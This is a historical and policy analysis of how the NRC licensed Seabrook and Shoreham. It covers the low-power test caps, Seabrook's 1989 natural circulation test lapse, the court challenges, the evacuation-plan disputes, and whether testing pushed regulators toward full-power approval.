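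The company's engineers expected a full-power temperature rise of 59.4 degrees but assumed 57, which made the program overstate the energy by about four percent. That margin did little to cover the uncertainty in measuring the small rise at low power, which they admitted was about as large as the rise itself. The actual total could have been well above or below the computer's figure. Because the whole allowance was tiny, even a 100 percent error would have left the core only slightly used.

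Shoreham's tests released the energy of about 48 effective full-power hours, 64 times Seabrook's cap. Shoreham's reactor was smaller, so the ratio in megawatt-hours is about 46. At its cap, Seabrook's core would therefore hold about one forty-sixth as much cesium-137 as Shoreham's had.

The cap did less to reduce the danger of overheating. By the Way-Wigner formula, one hour after shutdown Seabrook would produce about 0.9 megawatts of decay heat if it had run for 15 hours at five percent power, and about 1.7 megawatts if it had run for three months at that level. But the heat would fade much faster after the short run, falling to about 0.1 megawatts a day after shutdown, compared with about 0.7 megawatts after the long one.

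In May 1989 the Commission cited the cap as a further reason why an accident during the tests was unlikely to harm anyone off the site. The cap limited contamination more than heat, and the Commission had imposed it in the same order as the cleanup fund, so the Commission probably also wanted to keep the cleanup within the cost it was making the owners cover. It is not clear whether the owners or someone at the NRC first suggested 0.75 hours. The owners needed the Commission's approval to run the reactor for longer.

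The license also had smaller conditions. Before going above five percent power, the company had to add a reading on decay heat removal and one on hydrogen to a control room display that helps operators in an emergency. It could wait until the first refueling to fix the display's other faults, because operators could get the same information elsewhere in the control room. Three days before the NRC issued the license, the company also reported to the agency on its $1.06 billion of property insurance.

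Seabrook's license was stricter than LILCO's 1985 license about what would happen if the plant had to close, but more lenient about protecting neighbors during the tests. The Commission had dropped the warning requirement and declined to examine whether a bankrupt company could pay for safe operation. The plan for the Massachusetts towns was nominally an extra protection, but no board had yet approved it and Massachusetts refused to cooperate. In return, the owners had to limit contamination and guarantee money to remove it.

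This trade made sense if a serious accident at low power was very unlikely, because the more probable loss was a contaminated plant that nobody would run, as happened at Shoreham. But the Commission presented the fund as a response to one company's bankruptcy, even though a solvent owner can also end up with a reactor it cannot use.

### The operators' exercise and the last appeals

The Commission also required a licensing board to rule on a dispute over the operators' readiness before the license could take effect and testing could begin. The company held an emergency exercise on June 28 and 29, 1988, and the NRC's staff reported weaknesses in some of the operators' responses. The staff later concluded that the company had explained or dealt with them. On September 16, opponents filed a contention arguing that the operators were still not ready to run the reactor safely. The board ruled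 on January 30, 1989, that it would not hear the contention.

In May, Massachusetts, the town of Hampton and two citizens' groups asked the Commission to put the license on hold while they appealed. They argued that testing would irreversibly contaminate the plant and that the operators were inadequately trained. The Commission refused on May 18. It did not dispute that some changes to the core would be irreversible, but said this was not the kind of irreparable harm that justified a delay. It relied on the court ruling that had let Shoreham's tests go ahead in 1985. The cleanup fund supported the decision because it would pay to remove any contamination promptly, so public budgets would not have to.

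The Commission also addressed timing. It expected a licensing board to decide on full power by September 30, 1989, so the full-power license could follow within about five months. Bridenbaugh, who was now advising Seabrook's opponents, had found about the same average gap at earlier plants and had said that the two steps worked reasonably well then. The delays had made the Commission's argument much stronger than it would have been in 1986. By May 1989 FEMA had approved the plans for both states, a board had approved New Hampshire's, and a federal appeals court had upheld the rule allowing utility plans, so the tests were much less likely to turn out to be useless.

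The Commission said the exercise had tested the operators on larger and faster accidents than any it could reasonably expect at low power. It also thought the opponents had filed too late, 79 days after the exercise. If they won their appeal, they could still raise the issue before full power. A federal appeals court in Washington declined to intervene on May 25, and the NRC issued the license the next day.

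The same court returned to the question in January 1991, after the plant had received its full-power license. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Massachusetts v. NRC* (1991), it held that the NRC had not adequately explained why it rejected the challenge based on the exercise, but it left in place the Commission's decision to make the full-power license effective immediately. The opponents' win on the low-power license came twenty months after the NRC issued it, when the reactor was already radioactive.

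## What went wrong in Seabrook's tests, and did it hold up full power?

Seabrook's reactor first went critical on June 13, 1989, eighteen days after the NRC issued the low-power license. NRC inspectors had watched the company heat the plant to operating temperature. The NRC's *Report No. 50-443/89-80* (1989) described the control room staff as cautious, deliberate and careful to follow procedures, and judged the company ready for low-power testing. The inspectors noted one lapse in communication, when a supervisor could not tell them what work an engineer was doing on a valve. Managers called it an isolated incident.

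The physics tests took nine days. On June 22 the company began the last test in the low-power program, and within ten minutes the reactor had passed a limit at which the operators' instructions required them to shut it down.

### The natural circulation test

Pumps normally push water through the core of a pressurized water reactor. If they stop, the water can still circulate, because water heated by the core rises to the steam generators, which stand higher, gives up its heat there and sinks back. A reactor that loses its pumps depends on this natural circulation to remove decay heat, and the NRC began requiring a test of it after the Three Mile Island accident.

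Seabrook's new core gave off almost no decay heat, so the operators simulated it by running the chain reaction at about three percent power, or 102 megawatts. A core that has run for a long time gives off roughly that much decay heat in the first minutes after shutdown.

The written procedure required the operators to shut the reactor down if the water level in the pressurizer fell below 17 percent. The pressurizer is a tank, partly full of water, that keeps the cooling system under pressure. Its level falls when the water in the system cools and shrinks.

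New Hampshire's governor asked the state's attorney general to investigate what happened next. The times in the table come from the Office of the Attorney General's *Memorandum of Investigation Concerning Seabrook Low Power Testing Transient Event* (1989), and the starting level comes from the company's account in the NRC transcript *Seabrook Public Meeting* (1989).

| Time on June 22 | Pressurizer level | What happened |
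|---|---|---|
| 12:19 p.m. | 28 percent | Operators switched off the four main pumps |
| About 12:26 | Above 17 percent | A steam valve stuck fully open and began to overcool the reactor |
| 12:29 | 17 percent | The level reached the shutdown limit, and the test went on |
| 12:31 | 14.5 percent | Operators found the stuck valve and closed it |
| 12:32 to 12:34 | Rising | NRC inspectors told three company officials about the missed limit |
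| 12:36 | 21 percent | The shift supervisor ordered a shutdown |

The supervisor knew the level was falling. At 12:29 he told the director of the test that it was approaching "your limit". He then asked an operator to tell him when it reached 15 percent, and asked whether the operator could stop the fall. He ordered the shutdown seven minutes late, and did so because the pressure in the cooling system was climbing toward a second limit, rather than because of the falling level.

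The company, the NRC and the attorney general's office agreed that the public was never in danger. The procedures for full power required a shutdown only if the level fell below 5 percent. The test used a stricter limit of 17 percent because readings below that were not useful as data. The core was also almost unused. Seventeen minutes at three percent power would have used only about one percent of the energy that Seabrook's license allowed for all the tests.

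### Why the operators kept going

The attorney general's office named four causes. The operators had not been told clearly enough about the limits before the test. The company's policy on following test procedures was ambiguous. Managers in the control room did not step in because they did not know the limits. Finally, the presence of 57 people in the room, many of them trainees watching the test, may have affected the decisions of those in charge.

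The company had also divided responsibility between two groups. A startup crew planned the test and could end it, but could only recommend shutting down the reactor. The operations crew, under the shift supervisor, had the authority to shut it down. The supervisor's words, "your limit", suggest he saw the 17 percent figure as the startup crew's concern. The startup crew did not press him until an NRC inspector spoke up.

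This explanation is plausible but partly second-hand. State investigators interviewed seven company employees, watched a videotape of the control panels and had the company replay the event on its simulator. They did not interview the shift supervisor, although the company offered to make him available. They put one question to him indirectly and decided that the other accounts agreed well enough.

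The first official notice of the event was also incomplete. *Manual Reactor Trip During Natural Circulation Testing* (1989), which the NRC's regional staff issued that day, attributed the shutdown to rising pressure and did not mention the missed limit, even though three NRC officials, including the regional office's deputy head, had been in the control room. The notice described its information as not yet verified.

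### Six and a half months shut down

The company made matters worse by discussing a restart with the NRC on June 22 and 23, before it had finished investigating what went wrong. The attorney general's office blamed both sides for the misunderstanding, because the NRC had not made clear what it expected the company to do first. On June 23 the NRC's regional administrator, William Russell, confirmed in a letter that the company would review the event, correct the problems and not restart the reactor until he agreed.

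In September, Edward Brown, who now headed the company's Seabrook division, admitted at the public meeting that his managers should have waited. Part of the audience jeered when he spoke of excellence and safety. He had already reorganized his senior staff, making Ted Feigenbaum chief operating officer and putting Bruce Drawbridge, from another New England nuclear company, in charge of running and maintaining the plant.

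Bachmann (1990), a lawyer for the NRC's staff, sent an appeal board the agency's account of the outcome. A special inspection team found several violations but concluded that the operators had otherwise performed well. After a September 7 meeting with the NRC about possible enforcement, the company expanded its correction plan to 55 items. It adopted a stricter policy on following procedures and trained the startup staff together with the operators. In December, NRC inspectors still saw minor departures from procedure in simulator drills, but they found the overall standard acceptable. On January 9, 1990, Russell sent a letter agreeing that the reactor could restart and imposing no fine.

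The low-power stage exposed a weakness in the company's management when a mistake could do little harm, as its supporters had claimed it would. Inspectors had missed the weakness when they cleared the company three weeks earlier. The Commission had counted early discovery of problems as a benefit at Shoreham, where there was little evidence of it. Seabrook provides better evidence, and the early discovery mattered there because the plant went on to run.

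The regional office had also stopped the reactor within a day, without a hearing, but it never treated the event as a reason to refuse full power. The company had to satisfy Russell that it had corrected its mistakes. A licensing board had rejected the intervenors' attempt to reopen the licensing hearing over the test, and their appeal was still pending when Russell cleared the restart.

### The January review

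The shutdown probably delayed full power by two months at most. A fault in the system that protected the control room's air had already limited the plant to five percent power. According to *Seabrook SER Supplement No. 9* (Boger, 1989), a draft of the staff's safety review, the company expected to finish that repair by September 30, and inspectors checked it in early October. The licensing board did not authorize a full-power license until November 9. The reactor became free to restart two months after that ruling, and the Commission took nearly two months more to complete its review.

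Boger, an NRC official, wrote in December that the staff was preparing to issue the license by the end of January. The draft postponed seven items, including part of the initial test program, until after the plant had started.

On January 18 the NRC's staff told the commissioners that Seabrook was ready for full power. The intervenors had five minutes to reply. Diane Curran, a lawyer for one of them, complained in Harmon, Curran & Tousley's *Seabrook "readiness" review* (1990) that they had not seen the inspection reports the staff relied on. The reports' cover letters were dated January 8 and 9, but the intervenors received the reports on the afternoon of January 18, after the meeting. Curran concluded that the staff had deliberately withheld them.

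The dates do not prove that. Bachmann's January 17 letter to the appeal board listed the intervenors among the recipients of three of the reports, so the staff did send them out. But it did so the day before the meeting, more than a week after the reports were ready. Whatever the motive, the intervenors had no chance to use them when they addressed the commissioners.

Curran's most serious point came from an examination of the company's operators in November. During a simulated emergency, a relief valve stuck open. The procedure they were using did not mention the valve, so they left it alone until they reached another procedure that did. A stuck relief valve had started the loss of cooling water at Three Mile Island. Seabrook's operators had disregarded a written limit in June, and the stricter policy on procedures may have contributed to their following instructions too closely in November.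 The NRC's examiners instead blamed unclear company guidance about equipment that fails during an emergency, and listed the matter for later inspection. Three of the twelve people examined failed the simulator part.

Curran also pointed to a maintenance backlog, wrongly installed instruments, and a loss of cooling flow to the shut-down reactor that the staff traced to a procedural error. The loss did not threaten the fuel, because the core had run so little that it needed hardly any cooling by then. But the staff took these events from the plant's recent record, and many of them involved procedures, which the company had spent six months correcting. Curran asked the commissioners to investigate before approving full power.

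### A license with four questions open

The dispute over evacuation had been proceeding separately. *Litigation Report 1991-02* (Cordes, 1991), from the NRC's solicitor to the commissioners, includes the federal court opinion that later reviewed the license and set out its history. In December 1988, a licensing board approved New Hampshire's emergency plan. On November 7, 1989, an appeal board upheld most of that decision but sent back four issues. Two days later, the licensing board approved the owners' plan for the Massachusetts towns in a 281-page decision. The board found that the plan met all sixteen standards, that the 1988 exercise had revealed no fundamental flaw, and that the NRC could issue a full-power license despite the four open issues.

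On November 20 the board explained that it had relied on the exception for deficiencies that were "not significant for the plant in question", one of the grounds LILCO had used when it asked for 25 percent power. The intervenors asked the appeal board to cancel the authorization, but the Commission took over their request and rejected it on March 1, 1990. It accepted the licensing board's answers on all four issues:

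- **Schools.** The appeal board had asked whether school staff who would help to evacuate children needed to sign agreements. The Commission thought that enough adults would go with the children, and that the buses would not have to wait for the others.
- **People who needed special transport.** The appeal board doubted the accuracy of a survey meant to find them. The Commission thought that any error was probably too small to require more vehicles.
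- **Patients on advanced life support.** The estimates of how long it would take to evacuate them were still in doubt. The Commission thought the error was too small to make officials keep people indoors instead.
- **The beaches.** New Hampshire's plan allowed officials to tell beachgoers to shelter indoors, but gave too little detail on how. The Commission replied that the state already had a survey of buildings, that evacuation would be the main response, and that the buildings offered only "trivial" protection.

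The first three answers are reasonable, since each concerned a detail that planners could fix while the plant ran. The fourth is harder to accept. The intervenors' main argument was that summer beach crowds could not leave quickly and had nowhere adequate to shelter, yet the Commission used the poor quality of the shelters as a reason why the missing details did not matter. New Hampshire later dropped the sheltering option, except for telling people to shelter where they were, and the licensing board declared the issue resolved.

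The NRC issued the full-power license on March 15, 1990. A federal appeals court refused to suspend it. NRC inspectors began monitoring the power tests around the clock the next day and continued until August 31, with a break in May when the company modified the turbine.

### The 1991 court decision

Massachusetts and two citizens' groups challenged both licenses in the Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit, which decided *Massachusetts v. NRC* on January 25, 1991. Because appeals were still going on inside the NRC, the court could not yet review the whole licensing case or the Commission's refusal to examine whether the bankrupt lead owner could afford to run the plant. It ruled only on whether the Commission had acted reasonably in letting the full-power license take effect in the meantime, and held that it had.

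The intervenors won on one point about the low-power license, the NRC's refusal to hear their late challenge over the June 1988 emergency exercise. NRC inspectors had reported that staff in the plant's emergency centers did not question a very large simulated release of radiation despite only slight simulated fuel damage, and made little effort to find where the radiation was escaping.

The court accepted that the intervenors had filed too late, although it did not find the delay of about two months exceptional. But it said the appeal board should also have considered how important the alleged faults were. The board had called them easy to correct without answering the intervenors' expert, who said the faults showed serious shortcomings in the staff's competence. The court sent the question back for a proper explanation.

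The court left both licenses in force. The judges reasoned that shutting down a working plant would be "immensely disruptive" and that the NRC might reach the same result after explaining its decision. The company had also been due to repeat the full exercise in December 1990, and a clean result would probably make the question moot.

The remedy made sense for a plant already running at full power, and a new exercise was better evidence of the staff's competence than an argument about the old one. But the intervenors had raised the matter eight months before the low-power license, when a hearing would have delayed only a test. The natural circulation test had since shown that their general worry was reasonable, though that test involved different staff and a different kind of mistake.

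### Could the evacuation dispute have stopped the plant?

Massachusetts came closest to stopping Seabrook in 1987, when the NRC withheld the low-power license because there was no emergency plan for the state's six nearby towns. Once the NRC agreed to accept plans written by utilities, the state's refusal to take part was no longer enough to stop the plant. The intervenors then had to show that no plan could work.

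They tried to do this by offering testimony from four experts on the radiation doses that people on the beaches would receive in particular accidents. One of the experts was Gordon Thompson, who had earlier warned about prolonged low-power operation. The licensing board refused to hear them, and the Commission agreed on March 1, 1990. It held that a plan was adequate if it properly met the sixteen standards, which were based on a range of accidents. The plan did not have to keep doses below any set level or clear the beaches within any set time. The Commission compared emergency plans to a ship's lifeboats, a last line of defense that would almost never be needed.

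At the court hearing, a judge asked Robert Backus, the lawyer for the Seacoast Anti-Pollution League, whether he meant that the NRC could not license a plant if protection was impossible, and that the choice of site was the cause. Backus said yes to both. The judges thought his reading of the rule was plausible and "perhaps even desirable as a matter of policy", but they also found the NRC's reading reasonable and deferred to it.

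One argument for the NRC's reading is that an expert can always imagine an accident too fast for an evacuation to work, so a test based on particular accidents might rule out many sites where the actual risk was very small. The court also noted that the intervenors could have asked the NRC for stricter rules at Seabrook because of its special circumstances, but had not.

But this reading meant that by 1990 the evacuation dispute could not realistically block Seabrook's license. A plan could fail because it lacked something the owners or the state could then add, but not simply because the beaches were crowded and the roads were slow, which nobody could change. The hearings improved the plans and took several years, but they could not lead to a refusal on the ground that mattered most to the opponents.

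In January 1990 a congressman asked the NRC's chairman whether a site's being unusually hard to evacuate should count against its emergency plan. Carr (1990) answered that the difficulty was relevant because planners had to deal with it. He added that many of the country's roughly 70 licensed sites had such problems, and that the NRC had found reasonable assurance of protection in every case. The agency had just adopted a rule for future plants that required companies seeking early site approval to identify anything that could seriously hinder emergency planning, such as limited roads out. Seabrook's construction permit was older than both that rule and the 1980 rule.

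## Did low-power approval create pressure toward full approval?

Shoreham and Seabrook both received full-power licenses after their low-power tests, although governments near both plants had refused to help plan an evacuation. Opponents had warned that the tests would push the NRC toward full approval. Their claim is that the low-power license made a full-power license more likely than it would have been on the evacuation evidence alone. Testing this claim means asking what the NRC would have decided about the same roads, plans and governments if the reactor had been finished but had never run.

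A finished plant creates pressure for full approval by itself, and LILCO had spent billions of dollars on Shoreham before it loaded any fuel. The low-power license could have added to that pressure by reassuring lenders, making the plant more expensive to close, leaving the courts unable to rule on the dispute, leading the NRC to relax its rules, or tying the company more closely to the project. The tests raised the cost of closing and ended an environmental lawsuit before any court had decided it. There is much less evidence that they changed the NRC's decision about evacuation.

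### Lenders

LILCO was the first to argue that a low-power license would help it borrow. Its financial witness told the licensing board in 1984 that investors would see permission to test as a good sign, but the Commission gave this no weight. The witness was speaking for a company that wanted the license, and later events give the forecast little support. LILCO got its license in July 1985 but was still close to bankruptcy when it settled with New York. Seabrook's lead owner sought bankruptcy protection fifteen months after the NRC let it load fuel.

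Lenders may still have charged LILCO slightly less interest after the license, even if the company remained in trouble. A fair test would compare its interest rates just before and just after July 3, 1985 with those of similar companies over the same weeks. Without that comparison, any effect is unproven. It was probably small, because a license to test brought in no revenue, and New York's Public Service Commission controlled the rates customers paid, which would determine whether LILCO could repay its debts.

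### The price of closing a used reactor

The tests added roughly $250 million to the cost of closing Shoreham, including dismantling and fuel. LILCO's own evidence suggests that part of this loss came very early. In June 1985, the county and state asked an NRC appeal board to delay the license for Phases III and IV. *Response of Long Island Lighting Company to Motion for Stay* (Irwin and Rolfe, 1985) opposed the delay and included an affidavit by John Leonard, the company's vice president for nuclear operations.

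Leonard put the price of the core at about $40 million, well below the county engineers' figure of $65 million. He said that the core lost all its value to other plants during Phase II, the two days of cold tests at 0.001 percent power. Its nearly 35,000 fuel rods held about ten million uranium pellets, arranged for this reactor's first period of operation. Another plant would have had to open the rods and repack the pellets, and once the fuel was radioactive, workers could do that only behind shielding, at a cost no buyer would pay. The Limerick plant eventually used the fuel, so Leonard was too pessimistic about its usefulness, but that does not show that LILCO could have sold it.

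The company's lawyers then used this loss to argue for going further. They said the fuel and the parts around it were already radioactive, so running at five percent would do little additional harm. Leonard put the extra cost at $13 million, his company's estimate for removing the fuel and decommissioning the plant. He also wrote that Phase II had already made that expense necessary, in which case the extra cost should have been zero. By 1992 the expected cost of dismantling was $186 million, about fourteen times his figure, partly because most of the contamination could still have been avoided in June 1985. Leonard wrote in his affidavit that the first two phases had not made the plant significantly radioactive outside the core.

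Loading the fuel had also created a deadline for testing. Shoreham's neutron sources, which operators need to calibrate the instruments that monitor the core, lose half their radioactivity in about 60 days, and LILCO had installed them in December. If testing did not begin by the end of June, Leonard wrote, workers would have to open the reactor and replace the sources, which would take at least 50 to 65 days. The NRC had allowed the first two phases without prejudice to later decisions, but six months later LILCO was citing the results of those phases as reasons to hurry the next two.

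This is good evidence of pressure to move from one stage of testing to the next, but the pressure to move from testing to full power was weaker. Once a reactor is contaminated, its owner must pay for the cleanup immediately if the reactor closes, or decades later if it runs. At a real interest rate of 3 percent, a $186 million bill put off for 40 years is worth about $57 million today, so running the plant would have saved roughly $130 million on cleanup. The saving would have been smaller in practice, because a reactor that has run for 40 years costs more to dismantle. This incentive was real but small beside the $5.5 billion plant and the rate increases in the settlement, and it did not stop New York and LILCO from closing Shoreham. At Seabrook, the cap on operation and the guaranteed cleanup fund reduced the incentive further.

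### Cuomo v. NRC

The lawsuit over Shoreham's tests shows how a limited approval can escape review. Governor Cuomo and Suffolk County sued under the National Environmental Policy Act, whose regulations require a federal agency to supplement an environmental study when "significant new circumstances" arise. The NRC's 1977 study of Shoreham had found that the benefits of the plant's electricity outweighed the harm of running it, and had not assessed low-power testing separately. In 1980 Congress barred the NRC from spending money to issue an operating license until it determined that an emergency plan existed. New York and the county argued that the plant was now unlikely to supply electricity because they refused to take part in emergency planning, and they wanted the NRC to study delaying the tests until the planning dispute was over.

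On July 3, 1985, the day the NRC issued the license, a federal appeals court in Washington refused to stop the tests. In the opinion, published by Environmental Law Reporter, the judges weighed four things: the petitioners' chance of winning, the irreparable harm they would suffer without a delay, the harm a delay would do to others, and the public interest. A strong showing on either of the first two could make up for a weaker one on the other, but the judges thought the petitioners were weak on both.

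On the merits, New York and the county complained about the missing benefit but had not identified any environmental effect of testing that the 1977 study had missed. The judges held that an agency need not redo a study to cover "remote and highly improbable consequences", and they thought it "virtually impossible to predict" how long the opposition to planning would last. On May 30 the county executive had issued an order that suggested the county might cooperate after all. State courts had quickly struck it down, but the executive and the county legislature were still fighting, and the county attorney had dismissed the law firm bringing the case. LILCO's lawyers told the NRC's appeal board that the firm no longer represented the county.

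The judges' caution about the future was reasonable in that confused month, though the legislature never gave way. They had less reason to rely on the NRC's statement that it would allow the tests even if it weighed their costs and benefits again. An agency that has already announced a study's result is a poor judge of whether the study is needed, and the court admitted that it had warned against prejudging such reconsiderations.

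The court agreed that making the reactor radioactive was irreversible, but did not consider this irreparable harm. The injury had to be "both certain and great", and the chance that testing would hurt workers or neighbors was too small. The petitioners' more convincing worry was about money, but they had little legal basis for pressing it. LILCO's lawyers had argued that LILCO would bear the cost of wasted fuel and decommissioning, so the cost could not injure the county or the state. LILCO's customers ended up paying most of the cost of closing Shoreham.

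The court was also unpersuaded by LILCO's claims of harm. It said that early testing would be useful only if the plant later ran at full power, which nobody could predict, and that the company had taken its own risks by hiring experts and buying neutron sources before it had a license. The court's reasoning was more even-handed than the Commission's February order.

New York and the county had also warned that if the tests went ahead, no court could give them a useful remedy. The judges replied that this restated the complaint about irreversible change. They added that nobody claimed the license would be unreviewable after testing, and cited the same court's 1984 decision on the Diablo Canyon plant in California, which held that claims about a low-power hearing could still be decided after the tests ended.

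Twenty months later, a different panel of that court dismissed the case as moot because the tests had already taken place. The opinion, also in Environmental Law Reporter, set out several arguments that the judges did not decide. The NRC argued that the governments should not be able to block a plant by citing changed circumstances they had created themselves. LILCO argued that the petitioners had missed a 60-day deadline to challenge the Commission's June 1984 refusal to supplement the study.

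The two rulings can be reconciled. A safety hearing may still be useful after the first tests, because the license remains in force, while a study of whether to contaminate a reactor has little use once the reactor is contaminated. But the petitioners had predicted this outcome. Their claim was too speculative to justify delaying the tests, and once the tests were done it was too late for a remedy. The 1985 tests took three months and the lawsuit more than two years, so the NRC never had to defend its environmental reasoning in a final judgment.

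The ruling removed an obstacle to testing but did not resolve the dispute over evacuation. The Commission cited it in May 1989 when it refused to delay the low-power license for Seabrook's owners. The courts became still more reluctant to intervene once a plant was in service. In 1991, in *Massachusetts v. NRC*, the same court allowed Seabrook to keep running even though the NRC had not adequately explained one of its decisions.

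Shoreham's supporters, like its opponents before them, objected when the NRC approved steps toward the outcome they opposed, in this case closure, that were hard to reverse. After the settlement, LILCO asked to be relieved of the expense of keeping the plant and its staff ready for full power. Cutchin, the NRC staff's lawyer, wrote that the staff knew it had to avoid "segmentation", or dividing one large action into small ones that escape environmental study. In 1990 the plant's supporters argued that this was happening anyway and, according to the NRC, called the staff's measures "de facto" decommissioning. The staff had already issued two of the changes they opposed, covering security and emergency preparedness, so any hearing on those would have come afterward.

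### Rules for finished plants

The NRC repeatedly changed or waived its requirements in ways that helped these two plants. The state of each reactor at the time of these changes and waivers helps show whether low-power operation was the reason for them.

| Date | What the NRC did | Shoreham's reactor | Seabrook's reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1982 | Allowed operation up to five percent without findings on offsite emergency plans | Under construction | Under construction |
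| February 1985 | Let LILCO test without a qualified onsite power supply | Loaded with fuel, three days before its first chain reaction | Under construction |
| Fall 1987 | Let utility plans count toward a full-power license | Tests finished | Loaded with fuel, never started |
| September 1988 | Dropped the siren requirement for low-power tests | Tests finished | Loaded with fuel, never started |

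Seabrook needed the 1987 rule as much as Shoreham did, and its reactor did not start until June 1989. Both companies had built plants that the existing rule kept from operating, which gave the Commission a reason to change the rule that had nothing to do with a radioactive core.

The NRC once openly gave weight to a plant's near-completion. Its February 1985 order counted in LILCO's favor that the diesel problem had arisen "when the plant was almost complete". Commissioner Asselstine rejected that reasoning in his dissent and warned that easy waivers would produce "a patchwork of regulatory standards". He was right that completion has no bearing on whether a backup generator will start. The majority could answer that the cost of delay is a legitimate concern once safety is assured, but the same argument favors every company that builds first and resolves its problems later.

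The majority also insisted that its order was "entirely without prejudice to ongoing reviews and hearings". The record of the NRC's boards supports this. Shoreham had already run its first chain reaction when the licensing board ruled against LILCO's emergency plan in 1985. LILCO's lawyers took comfort that the board had objected only to the plan's legal authority, but that objection alone was enough to block the license. After the tests, a book review in the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that the NRC's licensing and appeal boards had both ruled that Shoreham could not legally operate without a workable evacuation plan, although the Reagan administration was still trying to get it licensed. In 1987 the Commission turned down LILCO's request to run at 25 percent power, and in 1988 a board found fundamental flaws in the company's emergency exercise.

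None of these decisions suggests that a board felt bound by the low-power license. LILCO eventually succeeded because the Commission changed the rule that the boards had to apply. That change helped much more than any sympathy for a contaminated plant, and Seabrook's owners could have benefited from it without testing their reactor.

### The company's commitment to Shoreham

The tests might have had more influence inside LILCO. *Organizational Escalation and Exit* (Ross and Staw, 1993) examines the company as a case of escalating commitment, the tendency to put more into a failing project because of what has already gone into it. Shoreham's estimated cost rose from $75 million when LILCO announced the plant in 1966 to more than $5 billion 23 years later. The Long Island Power Authority gives an original estimate of $65 million and a final cost of nearly $5.5 billion.

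Ross and Staw concluded that the Shoreham case supported a temporal model, in which the reasons for continuing a project change as it ages. In the version they had developed in the 1980s, managers begin because they expect a good return. When results disappoint, they also want to justify their earlier choices, to themselves and to others. Later the project becomes part of the organization, with departments, budgets and outside allies that depend on it. It is then hard to abandon, even for managers who no longer expect it to pay. At Shoreham, a negotiated agreement with New York State ended the project.

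By that account, the commitment was far advanced before the reactor started. Eighteen of the 23 years had passed by December 1984, when the NRC issued the first license to load fuel. Ross and Staw describe LILCO as abandoning the plant "without its ever having begun operation", so they do not count the low-power tests as operation.

At this late stage, according to Leonard's affidavit, about 300 people worked on the plant's staff and another 300 supported it from other departments. They had been through layoffs, pay cuts and a strike, and he feared that they would leave if testing did not begin. "They are at Shoreham for one purpose: to operate the plant," he wrote. This resembles the last stage of the model, but Leonard had an interest in emphasizing the risk that staff would leave, and the company had assembled them before it could test anything. If the tests strengthened LILCO's attachment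 to Shoreham, the effect did not last. In May 1988, less than a year after the final shutdown, the company tentatively agreed to sell the plant for one dollar.

Aron (1997), in *Licensed to Kill?*, attributed Shoreham's failure mainly to causes outside the company. According to *Nuclear power plant siting decisions* (2019), a post on the philosopher Daniel Little's blog *Understanding Society*, she blamed a collapse of trust among LILCO, the public, officials and the NRC. LILCO had enlarged the plant partway through the project, and both the company and the NRC had underestimated the problem of evacuating Long Island. The Three Mile Island accident made residents more fearful, and the newspaper *Newsday* added to their distrust. Aron, whose chapter on the full-power license has a title beginning "Dead on arrival", concluded that intense public opposition, with the governor in a key role,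 had stopped the plant, and that the faults of the NRC's licensing process were "largely irrelevant to the outcome".

If Aron is right, low-power approval could not have forced Shoreham into service, because the NRC did not control the decision that mattered. The settlement supports her view, but she probably understates the NRC's part in how the plant closed. Governor Cuomo stepped up his efforts to negotiate after the 1987 rule made a license more likely, and LILCO kept pursuing the license in case the deal collapsed. The prospect of full-power operation gave the company something to bargain with, though that prospect came more from the new rule than from the low-power tests.

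At Seabrook, the pattern began even earlier. Donald Stever, an assistant attorney general who represented the public in New Hampshire's review of the plant, argued in a 1980 book about its licensing that a utility was already committed to its site by the time a state reviewed the proposal, because it had spent too much on studying that site to consider others seriously. The company would then design its comparison of sites to confirm its choice. Understanding Society treats this as a structural bias in regulation, since the company arrives with detailed evidence for one option while residents and independent experts struggle to make their concerns heard. At Seabrook, the choice of location largely determined the evacuation problem well over a decade before the reactor ran.

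### Plants that passed and plants that dropped out

After the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC resumed licensing new reactors in 1980. By 1996 roughly fifty had received low-power licenses, and every one of them went on to receive a full-power license. Shoreham was the only one that never ran commercially. The waits varied a good deal:

| Reactor | Low-power license | Full-power license | Wait | Main reason for the wait |
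|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diablo Canyon 1, California | September 1981 | November 1984 | 37 months | Errors in the design of earthquake supports |
| Grand Gulf 1, Mississippi | June 1982 | August 1984 | 26 months | Diesel generators and other technical problems |
| Limerick 1, Pennsylvania | October 1984 | August 1985 | 9 months | Hearings on emergency planning |
| Shoreham, New York | July 1985 | April 1989 | 45 months | Governments' refusal to plan |
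| Seabrook, New Hampshire | May 1989 | March 1990 | Nearly 10 months | Hearings on emergency planning, and its own test failure |

The county's engineers had calculated an average wait of less than five months for 15 earlier plants. The figure is a useful measure of an ordinary case, but not of the chance of success, because they counted only plants that had reached full power. It must also leave out Diablo Canyon and Grand Gulf, whose waits total 63 months. Fifteen waits averaging under five months total less than 75 months, so including those two reactors would leave the other 13 with an average of less than a month each.

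A low-power license did not always lead straight to testing. A few days after Diablo Canyon received its license, the owner discovered that engineers had used the wrong diagram to design some of the earthquake supports. The NRC suspended the license in November 1981, before the company had loaded any fuel, and did not fully restore it until 1984. The suspension had little physical effect because the reactor was still uncontaminated.

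A perfect record could mean that the NRC found it hard to refuse a plant that had already run, or that the weakest projects had been abandoned before low-power testing. At least two weak projects were abandoned this way. The NRC halted most construction at the Zimmer plant, near Cincinnati, in November 1982 because of doubts about its welds and inspection records. Zimmer was about 97 percent complete, but its owners gave it up as a nuclear plant in January 1984 and converted it to burn coal. At the Midland plant in Michigan, the ground had settled under some of the buildings. Its owner cancelled the project in July 1984 after spending about $4 billion, and the site later became a gas-fired plant. Neither plant had received fuel, which kept conversion much simpler, a point Governor Dukakis made when he asked Seabrook's owners to wait.

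A made-up example shows how much this sorting can matter. Suppose an agency faces 60 nearly finished plants, and ten have faults serious enough to give each an even chance of refusal. If all 60 reach a final decision, the expected number of refusals is five. If eight of the ten faulty plants drop out first, the expected number among the remaining 52 is one, and there is a one-in-four chance of none. In that case the agency would have approved every plant that reached a decision, even though the earlier tests had put no pressure on it.

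The Byron plant in Illinois gives some support to the idea that low-power approval created pressure toward full approval. In January 1984, before the plant had been tested, a licensing board refused to grant an operating license because it did not trust the contractors' quality control. An appeal board sent the case back, the company presented further inspections, and the licensing board approved the plant that October. No board ever refused a full-power license outright after a plant had been tested. But this was a single refusal, later reversed, and boards had little left to decide by the time most plants finished their tests.

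Seabrook offers the best chance to separate the two explanations because its owners waited so long to start the reactor. By the first chain reaction, the Commission had already accepted utility plans and most of Seabrook's emergency planning had been approved, so the tests could not have caused either decision. They could have influenced only the NRC's later decisions, mainly the approval of the plan for the Massachusetts towns and the Commission's answers to the last four questions about the New Hampshire plan.

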